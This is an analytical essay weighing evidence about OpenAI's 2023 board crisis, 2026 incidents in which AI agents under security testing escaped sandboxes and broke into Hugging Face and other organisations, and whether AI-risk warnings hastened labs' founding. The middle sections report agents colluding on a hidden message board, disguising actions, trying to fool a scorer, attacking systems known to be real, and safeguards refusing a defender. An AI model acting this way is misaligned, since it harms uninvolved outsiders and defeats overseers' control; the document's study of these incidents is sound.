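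The directors could have published the evidence because they already had it, although Sutskever had sent it to them in a disappearing email for fear of a leak. Employees who understood the accusations might have been less angry. But Sutskever knew the evidence as well as anyone, and he still came to support Altman's return. He said he did so because he feared the company would collapse, and publishing the evidence would not have removed that fear. However, he signed the letter only after the revolt had begun, and a full explanation on the Friday might have kept the revolt small enough for the company to survive without Altman.

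With more time, the directors could have interviewed the people named in the document, consulted Microsoft and prepared employees for a successor. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. But he also believed that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he heard about them. If the board had waited, it might therefore never have dismissed him.

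Only a comparison with what would have happened without the vote tests whether the dismissal backfired. People who say the directors should have explained themselves, or waited, are criticising how they carried out the dismissal. They could be right even if the dismissal left things no worse than keeping Altman would have.

The people involved had their own reasons for preferring one comparison over another. The political scientist Jack Levy observes that leaders defend their policies by emphasising the disasters that any alternative would have caused. OpenAI's executives argued this way when they told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned.

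### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Once the comparison is clear, process tracing can begin, and it starts from the rival explanations. One is that the failed dismissal weakened safety at OpenAI. Its main rival is that safety would have weakened just as much without it, because the company was turning from research to selling products. (It is also possible that safety did not weaken at all.)

A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if a claim is true. If the dismissal weakened safety by changing the board, the new directors must have been less able or less willing to press the company on safety than the people they replaced. If OpenAI had filled the seats with equally independent safety specialists, this version of the claim would be very unlikely to be true.

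The claim passes the test based on the testimony of one witness, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI. She said she was concerned because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience", the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. Passing does little to support the claim, because a company recovering from a crisis might well appoint experienced business people whatever the effect on safety.

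A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very unlikely to exist unless the claim were true. An example would be a message from 2024 in which an executive says that OpenAI can now close a safety team because the new directors won't object. The trial included hundreds of pieces of evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), but the main press accounts of it describe no message like that. Its absence is only weak evidence against the claim, because people seldom write such things down. The lawyers were also arguing about whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission, so nobody may have looked for such a message.

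Sutskever wrote his document before the dismissal, so it can't show what the dismissal caused, however damaging it is to Altman.

### Turning the traces into a probability

Bayes' rule shows how much each trace should change an investigator's mind. It works with odds, so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

new odds = old odds × (probability of the trace if the claim is true ÷ probability of the trace if it is false)

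Suppose an investigator begins with odds of 1 to 4 that the dismissal weakened safety. She puts the chance that the new directors would have less safety experience at 95% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false, so passing this hoop test multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6. She puts the chance of finding the incriminating message at 20% if the claim is true and 2% if it is false, so finding it multiplies the odds by 10.

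| What she finds | Odds | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.25 | 20% |
| Hoop test passed | 0.25 × 0.95/0.60 = 0.40 | 28% |
| Hoop test passed, smoking gun found | 0.40 × 0.20/0.02 = 3.96 | 80% |
| Hoop test passed, smoking gun sought but not found | 0.40 × 0.80/0.98 = 0.32 | 24% |
| Hoop test failed | 0.25 × 0.05/0.40 = 0.03 | 3% |

Failing the hoop test almost eliminates the claim, while passing it raises the claim's probability by only 8 percentage points. Finding the smoking gun makes the claim probable, but failing to find it lowers the probability by only 4 points. On these numbers, the evidence from the trial puts the claim's probability between 24% and 28%, depending on how thoroughly anyone has searched for the message.

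The inputs are all guesses, since nobody has a sample of 100 failed dismissals from which to count how often executives write incriminating messages. Changing one guess can change the conclusion. If such a message had a 10% chance of turning up even when the claim was false, perhaps because executives like to boast, finding it would multiply the odds by 2 instead of 10, and the final probability would be 44% instead of 80%. The starting odds matter too. With the original guesses about the evidence, someone who began with even odds would reach 94%, while the first investigator reached 80%.

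An investigator therefore has to publish the inputs along with the answer, and should preferably set them before the search. A reader who disagrees with one can then change it and repeat the calculation. A reader given only "80%" learns little more than that the investigator is fairly confident.

The multiplication also goes wrong if the probabilities for each new trace ignore the traces already counted. Suppose one witness's testimony multiplies the odds by 10 and raises the probability of the claim from 20% to 71%. If a second witness merely repeats what the first one told him, his testimony should barely change the odds, but counting it as another factor of 10 would raise the probability to 96%. The overlap between Sutskever's document and Murati's testimony creates this risk of double counting for anyone estimating how likely it is that Altman misled the board.

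### When two causes are each enough

In 2024, OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, and Campbell's team, which studied the risks of AGI. These closures are the most concrete sign that safety work weakened after the dismissal, but commercial pressure might have led to them even without it.

An outcome is overdetermined when several causes were each enough to produce it. Suppose, for illustration, that the failed dismissal alone would have brought a team's closure forward by 12 months, that commercial pressure alone would have done the same, and that both together also bring it forward by 12 months. If the directors had not voted, commercial pressure would still have closed the team on the same date, so the measured effect of the dismissal is 12 − 12 = 0 months. Removing only the commercial pressure also changes nothing. By this measure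 neither cause made any difference, although the team would have lasted another year if both had been absent.

Shapley attribution, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides the total among the causes instead. Each cause's share is the average change it makes when the causes are added one at a time, in every possible order. The dismissal contributes 12 months when added first and none when added after commercial pressure.

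share of the dismissal = ½ × (12 − 0) + ½ × (12 − 12) = 6 months

Commercial pressure gets the other 6. These figures don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much longer would the team have lasted if the directors had not voted? | 0 months |
| How much longer would it have lasted with neither cause present? | 12 months |
| How should the 12 months be divided between the causes? | 6 months each |

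The claim of backfire depends on the figure of zero. A director deciding whether to vote also needs that figure, provided she can be sure of the commercial pressure. The 6-month figure may be useful for assigning blame or credit, but it isn't a forecast of what the team would have gained if the directors had not acted.

The shares also depend on how the investigator divides up the causes. If she splits commercial pressure into pressure from investors and competition from rivals, and either would have been enough on its own, then each of the three causes gets 4 months and the dismissal's share falls by a third.

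Calculating the dismissal's share by Shapley attribution also requires the investigator to say what the dismissal would have done at an OpenAI without commercial pressure. Fearon warns against counterfactuals that change this much. Measuring the dismissal's effect by removing it requires imagining only that the vote had not happened.

Nobody knows whether commercial pressure alone would have closed the team just as early. If there was a 75% chance that it would have, and otherwise the team would have lasted another 12 months, the dismissal shortened the team's life by an expected 0.25 × 12 = 3 months. The dispute about blame is then about the 75% estimate, which evidence about OpenAI's plans before November 2023 could change.

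### Did the attempt weaken safety?

The best evidence for the claim is how quickly the board changed. Three directors who had been willing to dismiss the chief executive were gone within days, and it is hard to see what else would have removed all three that week. Altman's return also showed that employees and an investor could reverse the board's most important decision, which any later director considering a dismissal would know.

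An untested power can restrain a chief executive who isn't sure whether it works. If Altman was unsure before November 2023 whether the board could remove him, the failed dismissal removed a restraint even though the board's legal powers stayed the same. The objection that the attempt merely revealed how weak the board already was overlooks this possibility. Altman's reported testimony doesn't establish how much he had worried about the board.

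Sutskever is another possible link. He helped lead the Superalignment team, so his break with Altman may have left it without a protector. He left OpenAI in 2024, and the company closed the team that year. But he said he left because he had a big new vision that suited a new company better, which doesn't support this link.

The first argument against the claim is that the old board had little control. The misleading report about GPT-4, Microsoft's test of the model in India without the safety committee's approval and Altman's false assurance to Murati all came before the dismissal. McCauley testified that the directors doubted what Altman was telling them. A board that learns about safety problems late, or by accident, provides little oversight, so replacing it may not have weakened oversight much. Campbell also described a gradual move from research towards commercial products during her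 years at OpenAI, which fits the rival explanation.

The closure of the teams is only a rough surrogate measure of safety. OpenAI gave members of both teams a chance to find other jobs in the company, and if they had continued the same research in those jobs, the closures might have changed little. Campbell looked for such a job, found no opening for the work she wanted to do and left. Her account makes it more likely that the closures caused a real loss, but she could speak with authority only about her own area, and Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness.

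The attempt may have had benefits too. It led to an investigation by an outside law firm, and it made Altman's treatment of the board a public issue. An estimate of net harm has to include both effects, though neither proves that any model became safer.

The harmful step, that the attempt weakened the board's oversight of safety, is "supported". The change of directors is well documented, and Campbell's testimony about their experience could have contradicted the claim but did not. The, claim falls short of "shown" because the old board's oversight was already failing and Toner might have lost her seat anyway. The larger claim, that safety at OpenAI ended up worse overall than it would have been without the attempt, is "plausible but untested".

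Whether the harm was foreseeable is a separate question. Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. This was a serious misjudgement. The directors could have avoided it by finding out how employees felt, although asking would have risked alerting Altman.

Better evidence probably exists inside OpenAI. Minutes from before and after November 2023 would show how often each board questioned a release, and budgets would show how much computing power the safety teams received. Internal messages might show why each team closed. If OpenAI had already decided by the summer of 2023 to close the two teams, the dismissal could not have caused that decision, and the claim would lose its most concrete example of harm.

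## Security tests of AI agents that harmed outsiders in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model that works through a task on its own by running software and reading the results. Companies run these tests to learn what a model could do if misused and to design safeguards before release, so this test led to the kind of attack it was meant to help prevent. The incident left millions of lines of logs, while the OpenAI board's dispute with Altman left few records of its consequences.

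In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI explains in its August report on the incident that it switched off the safeguards used in its public products because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to the internet, but some began getting out on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems, copied four private code repositories and read some private data.

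### What two sets of logs establish

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July. The company could tell that an AI system had carried it out, but didn't know which one. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July, after an alert about unusual activity in its own network. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. These matches would count as smoking-gun evidence in process tracing, because they would be very hard to explain if somebody else had been responsible.

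OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not meant to exist, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. To check for missing participants, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

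OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, the 700 that took part were at most 3.5% of them. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was spreading, over 90% quickly joined in after encountering the others' messages, so the 700 are not independent evidence of how often such agents attack outsiders. An estimate of how often tests end in attacks has to count this incident as one case.

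The investigators had six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI set the period they examined and could redact non-public information. They report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out. They did not examine the extent of the damage or how the behaviour arose in training. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had deliberately disguised. All the examples they found were small experiments, but a more careful disguise would have been harder to spot. They had too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

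The agents' reasons for breaking into Hugging Face are less certain than the fact that they did it. OpenAI describes agents looking for the test's solutions online. In a timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face also thought that the agents were trying to cheat and had inferred that it might host the solutions. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible.

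### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs from its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three, and neither had noticed the access.

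Anthropic told these agents in their instructions that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests, so they did not have to break out of anything to get online.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts of runs with internet access. It later found a fourth incident, from January, among them. Anthropic reported in September that it had then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. That total is a poor denominator for a rate based on the seven runs, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed any sign of internet access and many did not come from security tests.

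Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure because, based on the models' written reasoning, they had apparently believed that everything they attacked was simulated. By September it thought that it had trusted that reasoning too much, and that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

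The new explanation is based partly on resampling, in which researchers restart a model from some point in the transcript, change the evidence it sees and check whether it acts differently. They resampled Claude Mythos 5, which had published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the proof was unmistakable.

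A second model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. In July, Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that newer models might behave better. But when researchers reran the episode, the model usually kept attacking.

Resampling can test claims about how a model behaves, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the company had never run the security test.

### When safeguards refused a defender

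Hugging Face also complained about the safeguards on other companies' models. To work out what the intruder had done, it needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Fortune (2026) later identified the models that had refused as Anthropic's.

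The investor David Sacks concluded from the case that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

One case shows that safeguards can refuse a defender during an emergency, but it provides almost no evidence of how often they do. If a researcher picks one defender at random and finds that a model refused, the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. This case is even less informative because nobody picked it at random, and defenders who get help have little reason to announce it. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, published in The Batch, reports that another team had a similar experience, but that team also came forward because something had gone wrong.

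To measure the rate, researchers could submit the logs from a fixed list of past break-ins to each commercial model and record how many requests it refuses. They would also need to know how much time defenders lose. Hugging Face seems to have lost little because it had the staff and equipment to run another model, but a hospital without that equipment might lose days. Switching models also kept stolen credentials inside Hugging Face.

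An assessment of the safeguards should also count their benefits. OpenAI reports that its production safeguards would have flagged high-risk work in the ExploitGym test as unsafe. So the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running without the kind of safeguard that later hindered Hugging Face.

The claim that safeguards hindered this investigation is "supported". Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open-weight models, but it warned readers against the conclusion that would have best served that interest. The claim that safeguards do defenders more harm than good is "plausible but untested".

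### Would the same models have done harm without a test?

OpenAI's agents had already misused other people's accounts during ordinary training. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a security test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

| Episode | Security test? | How the agents got online | Effect on outsiders |
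|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training runs, May 2026 | No | OpenAI allowed it | Agents used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials |
| OpenAI test, July 2026 | Yes | Agents broke out | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic tests, from January 2026 | Yes | Access left open by mistake | Break-ins in four incidents |
| UK AI Security Institute test, reported August 2026 | Yes | Testers allowed it | Unauthorised actions on the live internet |

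In May, agents trespassed without instructions to attack anything. One agent that needed a missing file used somebody else's credentials to look for it on Hugging Face, and other agents broke out of their environment. OpenAI also found that agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on, because probing sometimes earned them a reward. The habit therefore came at least partly from training, and cancelling the July test would not have removed it.

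But the damage in May was much smaller, and several features of the July test made an attack more likely. Agents had instructions to exploit software, some had enough computing time to work for days, and huge numbers of them ran at once. Some tasks were also impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Without the test, this break-in at Hugging Face would almost certainly not have happened. It is unknown whether the same research model would have caused a similar break-in during a later training run.

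Customers using these models might have done less damage than the testers did. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by up to 100-fold when a model had the software and instructions of a public product. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Both companies were evaluating their own safeguards after the incidents, on cases they already knew. Companies also use capability tests to design those safeguards, so the safeguards might have been weaker without the tests.

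### The decision to test and the way it was done

Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. If that is correct, the harm came from a mistake in the set-up rather than from the decision to test.

OpenAI had sealed its environment, but not well enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Staff traced a 27 June alert from a monitoring tool to ExploitGym agents that were using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, other staff found that agents had taken control of that service. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed its security tests on 7 July, but the agents got out again the next day.

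OpenAI could therefore have kept the test and probably avoided harming Hugging Face by pausing for longer in late June or early July. The British case is different because the testers chose to allow internet access. Realistic tests sometimes need that access, and a test designed that way carries some risk to outsiders.

The decision to run a test deserves some of the blame, along with the set-up. If companies often make mistakes when they test agents, anyone deciding whether to run a test should expect them. Anthropic's environment had been open since at least January without anyone noticing. A fair assessment of testing would use companies' actual error rate, which nobody has measured.

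The harmful step is rated "shown" because the logs record how the tests led to the break-ins, and there is no serious argument that these break-ins would have happened anyway. The claim that capability tests do net harm is rated "plausible but untested". To settle it, someone would have to estimate how many attacks the tests prevent by improving safeguards.

### Can a harmful accident count as a benefit?

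The incidents led both companies to stop some of their work. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the known workloads that used models from the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped training the research model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported a further pause in August. Anthropic paused its security tests, and suspended higher-risk training tasks for several weeks. It also built a monitor that ends a test when an agent tries to escape, and asked outside testers to check that their environments are sealed and their tasks solvable.

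Some other measures don't belong on this list. Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April and moved roughly 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it did both before it knew about any of the break-ins. OpenAI imposed its strictest security rules on its new Astra models because it had decided they might have a critical level of hacking ability, and it might well have done so even if nobody had attacked Hugging Face.

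One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". What the companies learned from it is a consequence of the test, so an estimate of net harm should include it, but only to the extent that they would not have learned it anyway. OpenAI could have learned much of it from similar behaviour it had seen in May, June and early July, which did little or no damage to outsiders.

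The counterargument is that OpenAI had those warnings and did not learn enough from them. Anthropic also says that its checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. In Anthropic's later simulations of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so they may behave differently on real systems. Anthropic might not have learned as much from a perfectly sealed test.

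Even so, the lesson is a poor reason to run the next test the same way. Hugging Face and the other victims never agreed to take part, and most of the knowledge gained from harming them went to the companies. The lesson's value also depends on whether it changes what agents do, and a pause shows only that a company reacted. Someone outside the companies could measure the change better by counting break-ins per thousand tests before and after the new rules. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks. It will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which it did not have at OpenAI.

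## Whether fear of AI led to the founding of OpenAI

The evidence for the claim that people who feared AI helped to create companies like OpenAI and Anthropic consists mostly of emails and blog posts about ten years old, and of what people remember. By contrast, the two companies have logs of what their agents did in 2026. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, published in the magazine Palladium, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that the people who warned about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, inspired others to build it by spreading the belief that it was achievable and enormously powerful. He adds that they supplied DeepMind's early funding and much of the AI laboratories' research talent.

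The philosopher Émile Torres makes nearly the same charge in the Salon article *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Torres wants to stop the race to AGI, while Landau-Taylor opposes slowing AI down, but their agreement adds little evidence because they rely on many of the same events.

The argument that warnings about AI did net harm by leading to the founding of OpenAI requires four claims to be true: the warnings reached the founders, the warnings moved them to start the laboratory, the laboratory made AI advance faster, and the harm from that acceleration outweighed the benefit of any gain in safety.

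### What Altman had read by March 2015

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), the book became a best-seller and argues that AI might be a greater danger than nuclear weapons. Early in 2015 Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote a two-part blog post on the subject. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he said that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that Bostrom's book was the best thing he had seen on the topic.

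At the end of the second part he thanked the people who had read his drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded. That acknowledgement is smoking-gun evidence for the first link, because he would hardly have sent his drafts there if the warnings had not reached him.

The evidence about Musk is nearly as good. Landau-Taylor reports that Musk and Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a group that publicises the dangers of AI. The conference took place in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Musk also gave $10 million to study these dangers, according to *Superintelligence FAQ*. The first link therefore counts as "shown".

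The evidence is weaker for Yudkowsky personally. Neither of Altman's posts names him, and Smoking Robot reported that Yudkowsky wrote in December 2022 that, as far as he could remember, the two had never met. Any influence he had on Altman in 2015 probably came through his writing or through other people.

The conference is much weaker evidence for the second link. Landau-Taylor says the conference inspired OpenAI's founders, and they did start the company later that year. But people who already wanted to build AGI had good reason to attend a conference about it, so we can infer little from the founders' attendance about why they started OpenAI.

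### From regulation to a laboratory

Altman first proposed a legal remedy. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked governments to monitor companies working on superhuman AI, require safeguards and pay for safety research. He hoped regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates the post to the first week of March.

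Less than three months later, on 25 May, Altman emailed Musk that he had been "thinking a lot about whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email from the court record.

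This email is the strongest evidence for the second link. Altman began it by asking whether AI could be stopped, which he had no need to do if he only wanted a famous or profitable laboratory. He may have done so to win over Musk, who had called AI the biggest threat to human existence, but he had made the same argument publicly in March, when he was asking for regulation rather than money.

The email also shows that fear alone was not enough to lead Altman to start OpenAI. In March the same fear had led him to ask for regulation. By May he also believed that nobody could stop AI and that Google would otherwise build it first. In June he told Musk that he would hold back a letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. So the warnings gave him a reason to act, but he did not do what most of the people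 giving them were asking for.

Most of the documents about Google fit ordinary rivalry as well as they fit fear. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* recounts that Musk suggested calling the new laboratory "Freemind", to contrast with DeepMind's "one ring to rule them all" mindset. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". Either fear of AI in the wrong hands or a hatred of losing could have led him to write that.

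An email from September 2017 is harder to explain by rivalry alone. In it, Altman's co-founders Brockman and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one. But they wrote this almost two years after the founding, while arguing that Musk should not have control either. They also evidently could not rule out that ambition motivated Altman, since they asked him in the same email whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

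OpenAI's unusual structure is also ambiguous evidence about whether fear of AI led to its founding. In November 2015 Altman planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. An ambitious founder with no fear of AI would have had less reason to propose that. But a noble mission also helped OpenAI hire. Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talent, and Sutskever defended sharing research partly "for recruitment purposes".

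Some of the founders were also interested in AI before anyone warned them about it. Altman had studied in Stanford's AI laboratory, and Sutskever was working on AI at Google. They might eventually have started a laboratory without the warnings. The claim that the warnings helped lead to OpenAI being founded when it was, and in the form it took, is therefore "supported" rather than "shown".

### What the founders said afterwards

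Altman made his remark about Yudkowsky's part in starting OpenAI more than seven years after the founding. By then Yudkowsky was accusing companies like OpenAI of endangering everyone, and the remark implied that he was partly responsible for what he was condemning. Torres thinks the remark is accurate but that Altman was partly trolling. The remark is some evidence, because Altman knew firsthand why he started OpenAI. But he had a reason to make it whether or not it was true, so a letter from 2015 crediting Yudkowsky would be much stronger evidence.

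Musk told the jury in 2026 that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026). He said he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and settled on an open-source non-profit (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). This account agrees with the emails about Google. But Musk was seeking more than $150 billion on the ground that OpenAI had betrayed a charitable mission, so he benefited from making its founding sound selfless. He also acknowledged in court that his own AI company is run for profit (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026).

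Musk's memory is not reliable evidence either. The Decoder quotes him as testifying that he came up with the idea for OpenAI. But in the email of 25 May, Altman proposes a laboratory, and Musk's whole reply is "Probably worth a conversation". They may have discussed it before, but an email written at the time deserves more weight than conflicting testimony given eleven years later.

Another statement by Musk counts against the charge. He told lawyers that he had avoided launching an AI company until 2023 for fear of doing more harm than good, according to Jacobs in *Musk vs. OpenAI trial begins with internal emails*. Since he co-founded OpenAI, he presumably meant a company of his own. If this is true, the warnings delayed one laboratory while helping to start another. Nobody knows how many other people the warnings deterred, because decisions not to found a company are rarely recorded. Counting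 only the laboratories that the warnings inspired will therefore exaggerate their effect on the total.

### DeepMind's first investors

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, certainly knew of the warnings. According to Torres, Legg contributed to a mailing list that Yudkowsky set up in 2001, and in 2011 he called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century" on Yudkowsky's website LessWrong.

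Torres also describes how DeepMind got its early funding. In 2010 Legg and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky had started with the investor Peter Thiel and the engineer Ray Kurzweil. Hassabis followed Thiel to his mansion and asked him to fund DeepMind, and Thiel invested $1.85 million. The following year DeepMind got money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who considers AGI by far the biggest risk of the century.

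Yudkowsky's circle almost certainly helped DeepMind get started, but it is less clear that fear had much to do with it. The mailing list's stated subjects included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the moment when AI begins to redesign itself, and the summit dealt with AI's promise as well as its dangers. Yudkowsky has changed his mind dramatically since he began writing in the early 2000s, according to the New Statesman (2025). Some of his influence on DeepMind may therefore date from when he was enthusiastic about AI, and speeding up AI out of enthusiasm is not a safety intervention that backfired.

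It is also doubtful that Thiel was motivated by fear of AI. He gave Yudkowsky's institute early funding, but he has said that regulating AI "hastens the antichrist". Someone afraid of AI would be unlikely to say that, though the remark is weak evidence of what he thought in 2010. Tallinn is a better example for Landau-Taylor, since Torres reports that Yudkowsky's blog posts had persuaded Tallinn that AI was dangerous.

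The answer also depends on what DeepMind would have done without them. Altman's remark that AGI was far outside respectable opinion at the time suggests that other investors would have been hard to find. Torres writes that without the summit DeepMind might not have got off the ground, "or at least not when it did". A later start is much easier to believe than no start at all, and the delay could have been only a few months. The claim that Yudkowsky's circle brought DeepMind's start forward is "supported", but the claim that *fear* of AI did so is "plausible but untested".

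If people who warned about AI helped to start DeepMind, and Musk then co-founded OpenAI partly to beat it, his rivalry with DeepMind was partly a result of their activities and not a wholly separate cause of OpenAI's founding. But Altman named Google in his email of May 2015, and Google had its own large AI group, Google Brain, and would have been competing in AI even without DeepMind.

### How much later without OpenAI?

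Assessing the third link requires imagining that Altman and Musk never started a laboratory and that everything else in 2015 stayed the same. Google is the main reason to think that little would have changed. Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design that OpenAI later used for its GPT models.

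OpenAI (2024) published an email from July 2017 in which Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics chips, roughly 170 times OpenAI's 600. He also described experiments at Google and Facebook that used many chips together on one problem. He wrote that, given enough hardware, "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found". If he was right, somebody would have built large language models soon after the chips allowed it, even without OpenAI.

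Sutskever had said something different in February 2016, when he told Musk that powerful ideas come from top people and that big computer clusters matter less. If he was right, a laboratory that gathers the best people could speed up AI progress considerably. But those people could have worked on AI without OpenAI. Musk says he recruited Sutskever from Google, and Sutskever would probably have continued doing research there.

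OpenAI immediately intensified the competition for researchers. On the day it launched in December 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone joining. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Higher pay is only a surrogate measure of faster progress, but by February Musk was also demanding a "high sense of urgency."

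The best argument for a long delay is that a company can have the chips without being willing to devote them to one enormous model. Not all large companies were convinced that it was worth doing. Big Technology reports that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote in an internal email that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI".

A simple model turns that difference in willingness into time. Suppose that OpenAI used k times as much computing for its largest model as the next company would have used at that date, and that the next company's largest model would have grown by a factor of g each year. Then

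delay in months = 12 × log k ÷ log g

| OpenAI's computing compared with the next company's | Delay if g = 10 | Delay if g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 months | 0 months |
| 3 times as much | 6 months | 12 months |
| 10 times as much | 12 months | 25 months |

The figure of 10 is Sutskever's 2017 forecast of how much faster AI hardware would become each year, and 3 is a more cautious guess. The model leaves out the time a rival would have needed to notice that very large language models were worth the money. Allowing up to a year for that gives an estimate that OpenAI's founding brought systems like GPT-4 forward by 0 to 36 months.

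That range is a judgement, and its two ends rest on different assumptions. Zero is right if Google would have built and released such a system just as soon without OpenAI. A figure near 36 is right if OpenAI was far more willing than anyone else to spend on a single model, and if its rivals' budgets would have grown slowly until OpenAI showed that a large model was worth the money. Google's internal plans from 2018 to 2022 could narrow the range considerably, because they would show how large a language model Google intended to build before it had to respond to OpenAI. Without such evidence, the third link is "plausible but untested".

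### Would a later start have been a safer one?

Even if fear of AI did speed up AI development, it might have done more good than harm. In one hypothetical world, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, no famous scientist worries about AI, and nobody starts DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese companies still develop language models, but they sell them quietly as business software for help desks and procurement. Nobody talks about general intelligence, so for years nobody tries making the models much larger.

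When somebody does, around 2027, chips are better and more plentiful than they were in 2020, so the models improve faster than they did in our world. Because hardly anyone has studied how to make them safe, companies treat bad behaviour as a technical fault to patch. In this history, AGI arrives only a little later, and people are less prepared for it.

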